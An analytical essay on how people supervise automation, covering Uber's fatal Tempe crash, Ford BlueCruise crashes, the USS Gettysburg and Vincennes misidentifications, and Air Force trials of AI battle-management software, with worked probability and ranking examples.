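Uber had programmed the car to wait one second before braking hard because the company was concerned that the software might detect a hazard that did not exist and make a violent manoeuvre in traffic. The delay applied whenever avoiding a collision required a deceleration of more than 7 metres per second squared, about 70% of the acceleration due to gravity, or a change in deceleration of more than 5 metres per second squared each second. During the delay, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator was supposed to recognize the danger and take over, but the car did not alert her that the delay had started.

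If the danger remained after a second, the car braked up to its limits only when this would prevent the collision altogether, not merely to reduce the force of an impact. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, so its response was weakest when it recognized a hazard too late to avoid a collision.

Removing the delay alone would probably have achieved little in Tempe. If the car had started to brake 1.2 seconds before impact, it would have taken about another second to reach maximum deceleration, and by a rough calculation it would still have hit Herzberg at more than 30 mph. After the crash, Uber removed the delay, allowed braking to build up four times as fast and let the car brake to make an impact less severe. With all three changes, the same calculation suggests the car would have hit her at a little over 20 mph, a speed pedestrians are much more likely to survive.

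One second was also very little time for an operator. About 19 minutes before the crash, the system sounded an alert because it was disengaging, and the same operator took control three seconds later. She may not have hurried, since it was not an emergency, but she did have an alert to respond to. In the crash, the alert sounded a fifth of a second before impact.

### What the operator could see

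A tablet on the centre console showed the route and the car's movement along it, but not that the software was switching between classifications. The car held a steady speed, as it would have on an empty road, and the system reported no faults during the trip.

The operator knew that the car was driving itself, so she did not have the kind of mode confusion that pilots experienced. The one-second delay counts as an indirect mode change, but the lack of transparency mattered more, because nothing showed her that the software kept reclassifying the object ahead.

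What the car should have shown the operator is less clear. On a busy street, the labels of many distant objects may change harmlessly, and if the car gave an alert for each change, operators would soon learn to ignore the alerts. A detailed display would draw their eyes from the road. The car could instead have slowed down whenever it had trouble classifying something near its path, which would have given both the software and the operator more time.

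### Where she was looking

A camera facing the operator showed that, while the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. She looked there 23 times in the last three minutes before the crash. Her final look down began about six seconds before impact and lasted five. Her account had been streaming a television show throughout the trip. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet just before the crash, but its data showed that she had not.

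The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start braking in time to avoid her. The range depends on when the driver would have seen her, since the car was coming out of a bend when its sensors first detected her. Police and investigators returned to the road at the same time of night with an officer standing in for Herzberg, and the test driver could see the officer from 637 feet away. The car's video makes the road look much darker than they found it.

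Uber originally put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record events on a laptop. In the autumn of 2017, it gave both jobs to a single operator because a new tablet made recording easier and the change let the company run more cars. The operator then had to look away from the road occasionally to use the tablet, and had no colleague to notice a hazard she missed or see her using a phone. Fortune (2019) reported that other developers, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two operators.

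### The emergency braking that Uber switched off

The Volvo came with collision warning and automatic emergency braking, both of which could detect pedestrians, but they switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The companies said this was because their radars used the same frequencies and might misread each other's signals, and because the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands.

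Volvo simulated what its system would have done, using 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle. The warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact and the brakes come on 1.4 seconds before. Even with no response from the driver, the simulated car avoided her in 17 of the 20 variations, because it slowed enough for her to get past. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

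These results are probably somewhat optimistic. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed that the sensors worked ideally, and the car was travelling at close to 43 mph, the top speed the pedestrian function was designed for. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organization, repeated the scenario on a closed course with a real car and a moving dummy, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and worked with Volvo on a rule for conflicting brake commands, which removed the technical obstacles to running both systems together.

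### A distracted operator or an unsupported job?

The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was that the operator, distracted by her phone throughout the trip, failed to monitor the road and the system. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against their complacency as contributing factors. It also cited Arizona's insufficient oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross there, possibly because methamphetamine had impaired her judgement.

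Marc Green objects to this ranking in *Death By Uber 4*. The operator had completed the route more than 70 times, and he argues that so many uneventful trips made a loss of vigilance inevitable. In his view, the NTSB recognized this but inexplicably still named her as the cause. He thinks terms such as "automation complacency" encourage investigators to look for the fault in a person's mind.

"Inevitable" is too strong a word for the operator's inattention. Attention drifts unintentionally, but she chose to stream a show when her main duty was to watch the road. Uber banned phone use and had trained her to look out for people crossing away from crosswalks. If she had been watching, Herzberg would probably have lived.

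Green is more persuasive about Uber's part. The NTSB wrote that people are "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures, yet Uber's design depended on a person doing this alone and at night. The company also had evidence that operators were breaking the rule. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it reviewed video from inside its cars and identified 18 operators who had used their phones. It did these reviews infrequently, usually only after someone had reported a problem, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's video before the crash. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put a second person in each car, and a camera system sounded a chime if the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds. Uber could have taken both measures earlier, without better perception software.

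Prosecutors did not charge Uber, which quickly reached a settlement with Herzberg's family, according to Streetsblog. A grand jury indicted the operator for negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

### Shared driving in ordinary cars

Private drivers now do a version of the operator's job without her three weeks of training. In partial automation, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches for hazards and system errors. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) examined two crashes from early 2024, in San Antonio and Philadelphia, in which Ford Mustang Mach-E cars using BlueCruise, Ford's partial automation system, hit stationary vehicles and killed three people. Neither the drivers nor the cars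 braked.

BlueCruise has a hands-free mode for certain mapped highways and a mode that requires drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. It can switch from the first to the second automatically, for instance when the driver accelerates past 80 mph, and the instrument panel shows a different icon for each. Data from part of the San Antonio trip, ending about five and a half minutes before the crash, include two such switches. Each triggered a visual alert, and the driver had his hands on the wheel within two seconds, so he seems to have coped with the mode changes that came with an alert.

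Another, much less visible change of rules occurs above 65 mph, where the system's speed control does not slow for a stationary vehicle even if it has detected one. Ford chose this because signs and bridges can look like stopped cars at long range, and sudden braking at high speed is dangerous. The owner's manual did not mention the limit. A driver who has felt the car slow for stopped traffic at 50 mph could reasonably expect the same at 75, which was roughly the car's speed in San Antonio. This kind of gap produces mode confusion, although the NTSB did not identify mode confusion as a cause of either crash. It attributed the San Antonio crash to distraction and overreliance on the automation, and the Philadelphia crash to the same two factors and the driver's alcohol impairment.

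Ford's cars monitor the driver's eyes, as Uber's did after the Tempe crash. The system alerts drivers who look away from the road for five continuous seconds, but a 0.2-second glance back restarts the count. A driver could look away 96% of the time without getting an alert. In the last five seconds before the San Antonio crash, the driver looked ahead three times, for a total of at most 0.4 seconds, and the system rated him as attentive with medium to high confidence.

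Recent experiments have studied how drivers supervise such systems. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) gave participants a simulated car that steered towards a collision with a motorcycle without warning, to imitate a perception failure like the one in Tempe. The experimenters varied the motorcycle's position so that participants could not learn where to look, but the automation failed in every automated trial, so participants could learn to expect a failure. The operator in Tempe had little reason to expect one. *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026) measured how soon drivers in a simulator looked at different places. They looked at the speedometer later when the car was driving itself than when they were taking over or handing back control. That could make them slower to notice a change of rules that depends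 on speed, but the study did not measure which mode they believed was active.

As of March 2026, the United States required manufacturers to report certain crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, but still had no federal standard for how well a car must monitor its driver. A recent federal standard for emergency braking covers stationary vehicles in conditions like those of the two Ford crashes. The NTSB, which can only make recommendations, asked NHTSA to require effective driver monitoring and recording of data from partial automation. It also asked Ford to make its system add up short distractions over time, and to distinguish a driver watching the road from one looking at a phone held in the same line of sight.

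## USS Gettysburg in 2024: a fused picture built on failing inputs

Early on 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18F Super Hornet over the Red Sea. About a minute later it fired at a second one and narrowly missed. Both jets were returning to the USS Harry S. Truman, the aircraft carrier the cruiser was there to protect. The two people aboard the first jet ejected and survived. Unlike the lone operator in Tempe, who was looking away from the road, the team on the Gettysburg was watching the air picture, but the people on watch did not know that the ship's IFF equipment had failed.

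The Navy released its investigation report on 4 December 2025. According to Marine Corps Times, the report runs to 152 pages, and the Navy blacked out many of its conclusions. The public record is therefore more complete about which equipment failed than about who made which decisions.

### How the ship builds its air picture

On an Aegis cruiser, the crew watches the fused picture in the combat information center, the ship's control room for combat. According to CAPSS (2026), an Indian defence think tank, the Gettysburg was the senior Aegis ship in the region, so its crew directed air defence for the whole carrier strike group.

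Five of the sources that feed the fused picture matter here, and all of them had problems that night.

| Source | What it adds | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| SPY-1, the ship's own radar | Position and motion of objects around the ship | Reduced coverage while a helicopter landed |
| E-2D Hawkeye, an early-warning aircraft | A radar view from above, which reaches past the ship's horizon | Radar malfunction |
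| Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC) | Radar measurements from other ships and aircraft, which every member combines into tracks | Trouble matching IFF replies to its tracks |
| Link 16, a radio data link | Tracks and orders, plus each aircraft's report of its own position and identity | Degraded for weeks, and down for about three hours that evening |
| IFF | Replies from friendly aircraft | Intermittent faults for weeks, and not working when the jets returned |

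A friendly jet can identify itself by answering an IFF query or by reporting over Link 16, and another ship that has identified it can pass the identity on. Each of these redundant routes depends on software attaching the right message to the right track. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes what sailors told investigators about several kinds of IFF fault. The display sometimes showed old replies, left out replies in Mode 5 (the current encrypted military signal), or showed replies that did not line up with the tracks from CEC. These faults came and went, so a sailor who saw the equipment working at the start of a watch could not assume that it still worked an hour later.

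Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, a commentary written before the investigation came out, claims that CEC was completely down, that the ship had not reported this, and that a working CEC would have ruled out the mistake. The passages journalists have quoted from the investigation support a weaker claim. Business Insider reports that early in the deployment the Navy found "significant degradation" in the ship's core interoperability system, affecting functions including tracking, identification and weapons coordination.

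### The night of 21 December

Marine Corps Times reports the investigation's timeline in universal time, which puts the shots late on 21 December, when it was already 22 December in the Red Sea.

| Universal time | Event |
|---|---|
| About 17:00 | The strike group launches planned strikes on Houthi forces in Yemen |
| About 18:00 to just after 21:00 | Link 16 is down |
| During the evening | The Houthis respond with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles, sooner than expected; commanders move strike jets to air defence |
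| Before 23:25 | The jets start back to the carrier; the watch changes, a helicopter lands on the cruiser, and IFF and the E-2D's radar malfunction |
| 23:25 | The first missile is in the air; someone calls "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit |
| By 23:26 | The cruiser has fired a second missile, which passes one or two aircraft lengths behind the second jet |
| Until almost 23:30 | The battle watch captain gives no order to cease fire |

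The Washington Times (2025) reports that the operators who took over at the watch change did not know about the IFF malfunction, so the returning jets appeared on their screens as unknown contacts. The team mistook them for anti-ship cruise missiles, which the ship had been fighting off earlier. A jet coming in to land also flies towards the carrier, much as a missile aimed at it would.

The crew also wrongly believed that every friendly aircraft had already landed, according to Marine Corps Times. The cruiser had taken no part in planning the strikes. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) quotes the investigators' finding that members of the watch did not understand the operation's timing or the plan for the aircraft to return. The captain told investigators that the reassignment of strike jets to air defence had surprised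 him and that he had called his superiors about it.

Almost simultaneously, at 23:25, the strike group's military lawyer saw "blue tracks," the colour for friendly forces, on what others had identified as a missile. So at least one display apparently showed the right identity while the cruiser was acting on the wrong one. Ships that share data are supposed to see the same picture, but when the links between them fail, each may see a different one, with nothing on the screen to indicate the difference.

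Word of a possible mistake then spread, but no order followed. TWZ reports that the cruiser's crew either ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire, and that the carrier and the cruiser gave the aircrews conflicting information. The second jet's pilot kept a hand on the ejection handle and tried to outrun the missile using the afterburners. He held off ejecting when he saw the missile's motor burn out.

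Both launches took place within about a minute, so an order would have had to come almost at once to prevent the second. The delay of almost five minutes therefore does not seem to have been the decisive failure, but it was still dangerous because the Gettysburg had also targeted a third friendly aircraft, at which it did not fire.

### What a missing reply means

A missing IFF reply is evidence about an aircraft only if the equipment would have shown a reply from a friendly one. Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a cause after an observation, makes the difference clear. Let $h$ be the probability, before the query, that a contact is a hostile missile, and let $m$ be the probability that a friendly jet produces no reply on the screen. Missiles never reply. After a query with no reply, the probability that the contact is a missile is

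$$P(\text{missile} \mid \text{no reply}) = \frac{h}{h + (1-h)\,m}.$$

Suppose, using numbers invented for illustration, that one in five such contacts is a missile, so $h = 0.2$, and that working equipment misses 5% of friendly jets, so $m = 0.05$. A missing reply then raises the probability of a missile from 20% to 83%. If the equipment is down, no friendly jet produces a reply, so $m = 1$ and the probability stays at 20%, even though the screen looks the same as when the equipment is working.

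If a crew thinks there is only a 90% chance that the equipment works, then $m = 0.9 \times 0.05 + 0.1 = 0.145$, and the probability of a missile is 63%. A small doubt about the equipment therefore makes the apparent evidence much weaker. The doubt matters even more with two contacts. For simplicity, we can assume they are either both jets or both missiles.

| What the crew believes about IFF | Missile, after one contact with no reply | Missiles, after two contacts with no reply |
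|---|---|---|
| It certainly works | 83% | 99% |
| It works with probability 90% | 63% | 71% |
| It is down | 20% | 20% |

One fault on the ship hides every reply, so the second missing reply adds little evidence that a jet is hostile. A crew that trusts the equipment still treats it as fresh confirmation, because two friendly jets would rarely both fail to answer. Shared errors therefore affect identification as well as the position estimates described earlier. In the Tornado case, by contrast, the fault was probably on the aircraft and would have affected only that aircraft.

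A fault in the ship's equipment affects all friendly aircraft, so the crew can test for it by querying an aircraft they have already identified, such as the E-2D overhead. In the example, if that aircraft does not appear to reply, the probability that the equipment works falls from 90% to 31%. The probability that the next contact that does not reply is a missile is then 26% instead of 63%. Passing the test would be less conclusive on a ship like the Gettysburg, whose faults came and went.

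Knowing about the fault would not have been enough, however. If the crew believed that every friendly aircraft had landed, they might have started with $h = 0.95$ rather than 0.2, and with the equipment down, the probability of a missile would have stayed at 95%. A single genuine reply, the best check on that mistaken belief, would have corrected it immediately. Without one, the crew's judgement depended largely on a plan they had not seen.

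### How "unknown" hid the fault

According to accounts of the investigation, the display showed the jets as unknown and the crew concluded that they were missiles. In the Tornado case, by contrast, Patriot's computer showed a missile symbol. "Unknown" was accurate, but the label covers both an aircraft that fails to answer a working query and one whose answer the ship cannot receive or process, and only the first is a reason for suspicion.

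A cruiser's display could separate the two, for instance by marking the identity "not checked" whenever the IFF equipment fails its own tests. But the faults on the Gettysburg included old replies and replies that did not attach to tracks, so the radio may have been working while the screen showed the wrong result. Self-tests of each component would miss such a fault. They would also have missed the problem on the Royal Majesty, where the receiver had changed to dead reckoning as designed.

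A system can also lose an aircraft's identity when tracking is interrupted. Until shortly before it opened fire, the ship had to reduce its SPY-1 coverage for the helicopter. If software drops a track during such a gap and starts a new one afterwards, the new track has no identity unless something restores the old identity. Navy Matters' *Network Lessons for Future Warfare* (2025) summarizes an interview in which Kevin Eyer, a former Aegis cruiser captain, said that IFF had at first identified the jet as friendly, before the ship shut down all its emissions to recover the helicopter. Eyer did not claim official knowledge, and he spoke before the Navy published its findings, which press accounts say describe reduced radar coverage. If he was right, the ship identified the jet correctly and then lost that identification, much as the car in Tempe lost a pedestrian's motion history whenever its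 label for her changed.

The new watch could also have learned about the fault from the people they relieved. TWZ reports that the crew did not properly pass information about system failures up the chain of command. Several sailors knew that IFF failed often, but the people making the decision did not get this information. Marine Corps Times reports that investigators described the result as an "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and IFF were working. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* adds that investigators faulted people up and down the chain of command for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology. Over-reliance usually develops with equipment that has a good record, but this crew trusted equipment with a bad one because no one had told them it was down.

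### Little practice together, and a fault across the fleet

The Gettysburg had operated with the strike group on only seven of the previous 45 days. The two ships had spent nearly 60% of their time at sea apart, and the cruiser had reached the Red Sea only on 18 December. Before the deployment, the Navy had cut an exercise for the whole group from ten days to two because it was short of refueling ships. A strike group official told investigators that the group had had no chance to find out what did not work and try something else.

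Shared practice matters for identification because much of the evidence is informal. People who have worked together know roughly when the jets come back and whom to call about an odd contact. They are also more likely to challenge each other, which the Navy calls "forceful backup." According to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*, investigators found that people on watch across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the incident but did not speak up as they had been trained to. The investigators also thought physical and psychological factors may have impaired the crew's grasp of events. Fabey's *Investigations highlight mishaps of USS Harry S Truman deployment* reports that the strike group had spent several hours defending itself against missiles and drones.

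A Navy officer who briefed reporters on the investigation said the fault in how IFF worked with other systems was "not just a cruiser issue" but existed "across the board." More than 30 surface ships had taken part in the fighting, and the Navy had found several software faults in Aegis that posed some risk to their crews. By December 2025, the Navy had spent over $55 million since the incident on correcting Aegis deficiencies and had started 15 training initiatives.

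The official summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), lists a lack of shared training, forceful backup and cohesion as contributing factors, but does not mention IFF or software. The Navy's repair spending suggests that it did not think better teamwork was the whole remedy, although the summary alone would give that impression.

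As far as is publicly known, no other ship with the same fault shot down a friendly jet. This gives some support to the Navy's emphasis on the crew, but the comparison is weak. Other ships may have had better links, more practice with their carriers or fewer failures on the same night, and nobody has published how often their IFF failed while friendly aircraft were approaching.

### The judgement of the captain

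The investigators found the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent" and wrong given all the information available to him. They also found that he had low situation awareness, that his team could not help him regain it, and that earlier decisions, some beyond his control, had limited his choices.

The case against him rests partly on the ship's record. The faults in IFF and Link 16 had recurred for weeks, and the investigators concluded that he could have understood and reduced both the equipment problems and his crew's weaknesses. Without new software, he could, for example, have required a check of the IFF equipment at each watch change, or a call to the carrier before firing on any contact near its landing pattern. According to The Washington Times, the report also cites "multiple data points" that should have shown the jets to be friendly.

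There is also a good case for the captain. In Woods and Sarter's terms, the investigators judged him, with hindsight, by the data that were available rather than by what was observable to him within seconds. His team believed the contacts were missiles, nothing on his display contradicted them, and there was a real risk that waiting would let a missile hit the carrier. Bradley Martin, a retired Navy captain and researcher at the RAND Corporation, told Task & Purpose that the equipment faults would have kept the ship from tracking aircraft properly, but he still considered the order to fire inappropriate and preventable.

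These positions conflict less than they seem to. The display misled the captain about two contacts, but he had reason to know that it could. His decision to fire is easier to defend than his conduct in the weeks before. The second shot is harder to defend than the first because warnings were already on the radio, although he had very little time to hear and act on them.

The investigation also concluded that the admiral commanding the strike group should have stopped the second shot. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he had failed to assess the total risk from the group's equipment and lack of proficiency. Each problem may have looked tolerable to the people who knew about it, but nobody had considered what would happen if several occurred together.

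The captain left the ship in January 2025. Station HYPO wrote that the Navy had not relieved him for cause, and the Navy has declined to say whom it disciplined or how.

### USS Vincennes: correct data, wrong reading

When USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people aboard, the ship's data were largely right. The recordings showed a climbing airliner with a civilian IFF code, while crew members reported a descending Iranian F-14 fighter.

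The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, concluded that stress had probably played a part and that crew members had unconsciously fitted the data to the attack they expected. An operator had also reported a military IFF code, which may have come from another aircraft near the airport the airliner had left. Other team members then interpreted what they saw as further signs of a fighter.

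The two crews would have needed different help. IFF was working on the Vincennes, but the team still made the mistake because they gave more weight to one wrong report than to the correct civilian code. Better sensors would probably have changed little. To see whether the aircraft was climbing, an operator had to compare successive altitude readings on a small screen, so a display that made the climb obvious might have helped. Such a display might also have helped the Gettysburg's crew, but they more urgently needed to know that IFF was down.

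The contrast is only partial, because the Gettysburg's crew also overlooked evidence that the aircraft were friendly. Both crews had recently been in combat, expected an attack and had little time. Under those conditions people interpret ambiguous information as a threat. The Georgetown comparison of Patriot and Aegis presented the Navy's reliance on several people to identify a track as a safeguard, but it is a safeguard only if those people have independent information. On the Gettysburg they shared one display, and its incomplete picture could easily lead them all to the same mistake.

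### The F-15Es lost over Kuwait

In March 2026, during the first days of the US campaign against Iran, friendly fire destroyed three US F-15E fighters over Kuwait. JED's *From Iran to the Pacific, US Spectrum Gaps Are Coming Into Focus* (2026) reported that US Central Command had acknowledged the friendly fire. Kuwait also acknowledged it, but officials gave no cause while an investigation was under way, according to New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI*. Early accounts disagreed about whether a Kuwaiti fighter or a Patriot battery had fired. One commentator guessed that IFF had failed, but without official findings the losses are not evidence for or against any explanation of the Gettysburg's mistake.

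## AI battle-management trials of 2025 and 2026: how much work is saved

In April 2025 the US Air Force began a series of experiments with software that proposes what to do about the objects in an air picture. Air battle managers make these decisions, directing aircraft and other weapons from control centres and radar aircraft. The Gettysburg's crew erred at an earlier step, identification, when they mistook two jets for missiles. The experiments mostly took identification as given and tested how much software could speed up the decisions that follow.

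The Air Force calls the series DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. It has divided command and control into 52 decisions, and each DASH in 2025 dealt with one. Software companies and a team of military programmers had a week or two to build a tool for that decision while battle managers tested it. In MASH, held in May 2026, tools for all three 2025 decisions worked in sequence. The published results mostly concern speed and the number of options. Researchers from the Air Force's 711th Human Performance Wing also collected workload data, but the Air Force's public accounts contain no workload scores.

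### What the trials involved

*Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), an official release, describes the two phases of the first round. US and Canadian battle managers first fought a simulated battle with their usual tools. They then faced similar but not identical situations with new software from four companies and the military team. For each object, the software had to recommend actions that were possible, permissible and desirable, such as attacking an enemy or rescuing or resupplying someone.

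The second round, in July 2025, was about choosing the best available weapon for a known target. A DefenseScoop reporter watched part of it for *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025). The simulated battles lasted 45 minutes. When a tasking order reached the battle managers, the software also read it and gave them a ranked list of weapons in their area, often with reasons for the ranking. The choices included aircraft, Army missile-defence batteries, Navy destroyers, satellites and cyber operations.

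In the third round, British operators joined the Americans and Canadians. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the software now had to produce complete courses of action, with routes, fuel, timing and supporting forces. MASH then combined the three decisions. According to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), a program from the Air Force Research Laboratory passed data between tools from three teams in each simulation.

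| Trial | Decision | People without the software | With the software | Quality of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | What can be done about an object | No time published | Seven times faster; over twice as many problems answered | Three times as many valid solutions; errors on par with people's |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Which weapon suits a target | About 10 minutes, by one operator's account | Under 10 seconds; 30 times as many options | Errors on par with people's; one tool about 70% valid |
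| DASH 3, September 2025 | A complete course of action | About 19 minutes; 48% of options valid | Under a minute | 97% valid for the best tools |
| MASH, May 2026 | All three in sequence | 50 to 60 minutes, by one captain's account | Five or six taskings in the same time | No figures published |

The figures for DASH 2 conflict. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the trials, told DefenseScoop that the software made recommendations 16 times faster than people. If the software took ten seconds, people would have needed less than three minutes, but an operator said the manual process took about ten minutes. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Major General Robert Claude said the software produced ten options in about 8 seconds, while people took 16 minutes to produce three, which makes the software about 120 times faster. The officers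 may have been describing different tools or runs, or someone may have confused 16 times with 16 minutes. On any of these figures, the software drafts options much faster than people do.

The 97% for DASH 3 also needs care, because it describes the best tools, while the 48% describes typical human work. Even so, the 48% means that trained people who spent about 19 minutes on a plan got it wrong more often than right, so software had plenty of room to help.

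### Where the saving comes from

Searching for suitable assets takes up most of the time in a manual decision. Captain Steven Mohan, one of the battle managers in DASH 2, told DefenseScoop that a task is seldom as simple as putting one bomb on one aircraft. It may take two weapons on different aircraft, a third aircraft to gather intelligence and a data link to connect them. The battle manager has to find out which assets are available and in range, rule out those that will not work, and fit the rest together. Software can search a list of several hundred assets in seconds without skipping those at the end.

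Operators do forget some of their options. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger said that when he needs to investigate something, he thinks first of a reconnaissance aircraft, although a satellite might do the job without putting a crew in danger. He also said he lacked the training to make full use of other services' systems. The software is therefore most useful to him when it suggests unfamiliar systems, but those are also the suggestions he is least able to judge. He can see at once that a suggested aircraft is too far away, but has less to go on if the software suggests a satellite or a cyber operation.

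The time a team saves overall is smaller than the time the software saves on drafting, because someone still has to choose. If drafting takes $g$ seconds and the operator spends $c$ seconds checking each of $k$ options, the decision takes

$$t = g + kc.$$

A tool that answers in ten seconds makes drafting 60 times faster than the ten-minute manual process. If the operator then checks three options for a minute each, the decision takes 190 seconds, only about three times faster than before. Making the software instantaneous would save another ten seconds.

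MASH seems to have followed this pattern. Captain Adam Sochia says in Henley's *Space Force Integrates with Air Force in AI Sprint* that his team first needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking. A week later, it completed five or six in that time, or about 8 to 12 minutes each. The DASH 3 tools took less than a minute to produce a course of action, so human work probably took up most of the remaining time. Some of the improvement may also have come from a week's practice.

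Faster decisions also do not necessarily make a shift easier. Ohlund hopes commanders will use the software to pursue several attacks at once. A crew that goes from making one decision an hour to making five has less work per decision, but it has to understand five situations instead of one. Only the unpublished workload data could show whether the DASH crews were approaching a limit like the one in the missile experiment described earlier, beyond which operators performed worse.

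### Six thousand proposals in an hour

In DASH 2, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in one hour, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025). That is about 300 solutions per problem, or one every 0.6 seconds. The table shows how many of them one operator could check in an hour if they did nothing else.

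| Time per check | Checked in an hour | Checked per problem | Share of the 6,000 | Time to check them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 360 | 18 | 6% | Nearly 17 hours |
| 30 seconds | 120 | 6 | 2% | 50 hours |
| 1 minute | 60 | 3 | 1% | 100 hours |

Ten operators sharing the work would still need between 1.7 and 10 hours. Ten seconds is hardly enough to read an option that involves three aircraft and a satellite, so the lower rows are more realistic.

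Operators are not expected to read every option the software generates. Ohlund argues for generating many because the computer can explore many possibilities, the crew can carry out a few, and the others remain available if the situation changes. This is reasonable, but it means that the operator chooses from the three or six options the software ranked highest, after the ranking rule has excluded about 98% of the alternatives.

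Ohlund said that the tools ranked options by the commander's intent and the evolving situation. The companies have not published their ranking rules, but an invented example shows how much a ranking can depend on the weights. Suppose the software scores each option from 0 to 1 for speed and for safety. Option A gets 0.9 for speed and 0.4 for safety, and option B gets 0.5 and 0.9. If speed counts for 60% of the total, A wins by 0.70 to 0.66. If the two count equally, B wins by 0.70 to 0.65. In a list of 300 options, such a change in weights can move an option from the first screen to one that nobody opens. If the software changes the weights automatically as the situation develops, it has made an indirect mode change, and the operator sees only a different list.

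### Errors at the top of the list

Claude described one kind of mistake in DASH 2, in which the software could recommend a weapon with an infrared sensor for a target under cloud because it had not accounted for the weather. Such errors are more likely to reach the operator than their overall number suggests, because an option looks better when the software overlooks a difficulty with it.

Suppose that 30% of the 300 options for a problem ignore the cloud, that the scores of the sound options follow a normal distribution, and that the flawed options score one standard deviation higher on average because the software has not accounted for the weather. Flawed options then take, on average, more than 80% of the top three places, and an operator who reads only those three will often see only flawed options. The usual assurance that at least one of the three will be valid because 70% of all options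 are valid would hold only if the errors were independent and unrelated to the ranking. Several similar recommendations may be no better evidence than one, as with sensors that share an error.

About 70% of the output from one company's tool in DASH 2 was valid, and Ohlund said that a single change to the algorithm would have raised this to more than 90%. The Air Force did not report a run that confirmed this estimate. It is encouraging that one fault caused so many of the errors, because programmers can correct it once they know about it, but until then the errors come in groups.

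Some tools gave reasons for their rankings, which made battle managers more confident, according to DefenseScoop. Reasons help an operator catch a wrong fact, such as an aircraft that has already left, but they are less useful for catching an omission. If a tool lists range, fuel and readiness but not cloud, the operator has to notice the gap, much as the pilots in the simulator had to notice that the glideslope signal had disappeared. A statement that the tool had not checked the weather would help more than another reason in favour of the option.

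In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, Ohlund describes the operator's future role. An operator in the loop helps to build the decision. When the operator is on the loop, the computer makes all the recommendations and sorts them by priority, and the operator makes "some final decisions." Many writers use "on the loop" for a system that acts unless someone stops it, like Patriot in automatic mode, so Ohlund's version leaves the operator with more authority than the phrase usually implies. But the operator takes no part in the sorting, and so knows less about what the computer rejected and why.

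Better software makes it harder for an operator to see the value of disagreeing with it. Suppose an operator wrongly rejects 10% of valid options and catches half of the invalid ones. About a third of the operator's rejections are mistakes if 70% of the software's options are valid, but about 87% are mistakes if 97% are valid. In the second case, the operator still raises the share of valid options among those accepted from 97% to just over 98%. But operators who learn that the software is right in most disagreements will have good reason to object less often, and the remaining errors will then get through.

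### Three tools behind one screen

In MASH, each tool worked on the output of the one before it, which added another difficulty. The first recommended what to do about a target, the second matched weapons to those actions, and the third added supporting forces. If each tool gives a valid answer 90% of the time, errors are independent, and nobody corrects them along the way, then the whole sequence is valid about 73% of the time. At 97% each, it is valid about 91% of the time. An operator who checks only the final plan may find the fuel and timing correct even though the first tool recommended the wrong action.

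An error in the fused picture would pass through all three tools. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that the first tool also helped to identify and categorize objects, though Henley's release describes it only as recommending actions against a target. In either case, if a friendly jet is misidentified as a hostile missile, the later tools will quickly produce a list of ways to shoot it down.

The Air Force wants to be able to replace any of these tools when a better one appears. For MASH it gave them a common interface, so the screen looked the same whichever company's software was running. This spares operators from learning several displays, but it also removes a cue that the software has changed, and a new tool may rank the same options differently. Different software versions had already caused trouble for the 737 pilots. Showing each tool's name and version would help, but operators would also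 need to know how the versions differ.

### Maven and the size of the targeting staff

The Maven Smart System, a Defense Department platform that combines many data feeds on one display and helps with intelligence and targeting, is already in wide use. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* names Palantir as the main software contractor and gives a reported figure of more than 20,000 users in May 2025. Palantir claims the number doubles every six months, which would imply about 80,000 users by May 2026. In 2026 the Pentagon decided to make Maven a program of record, a formal and lasting part of its plans, according to CSET's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026).

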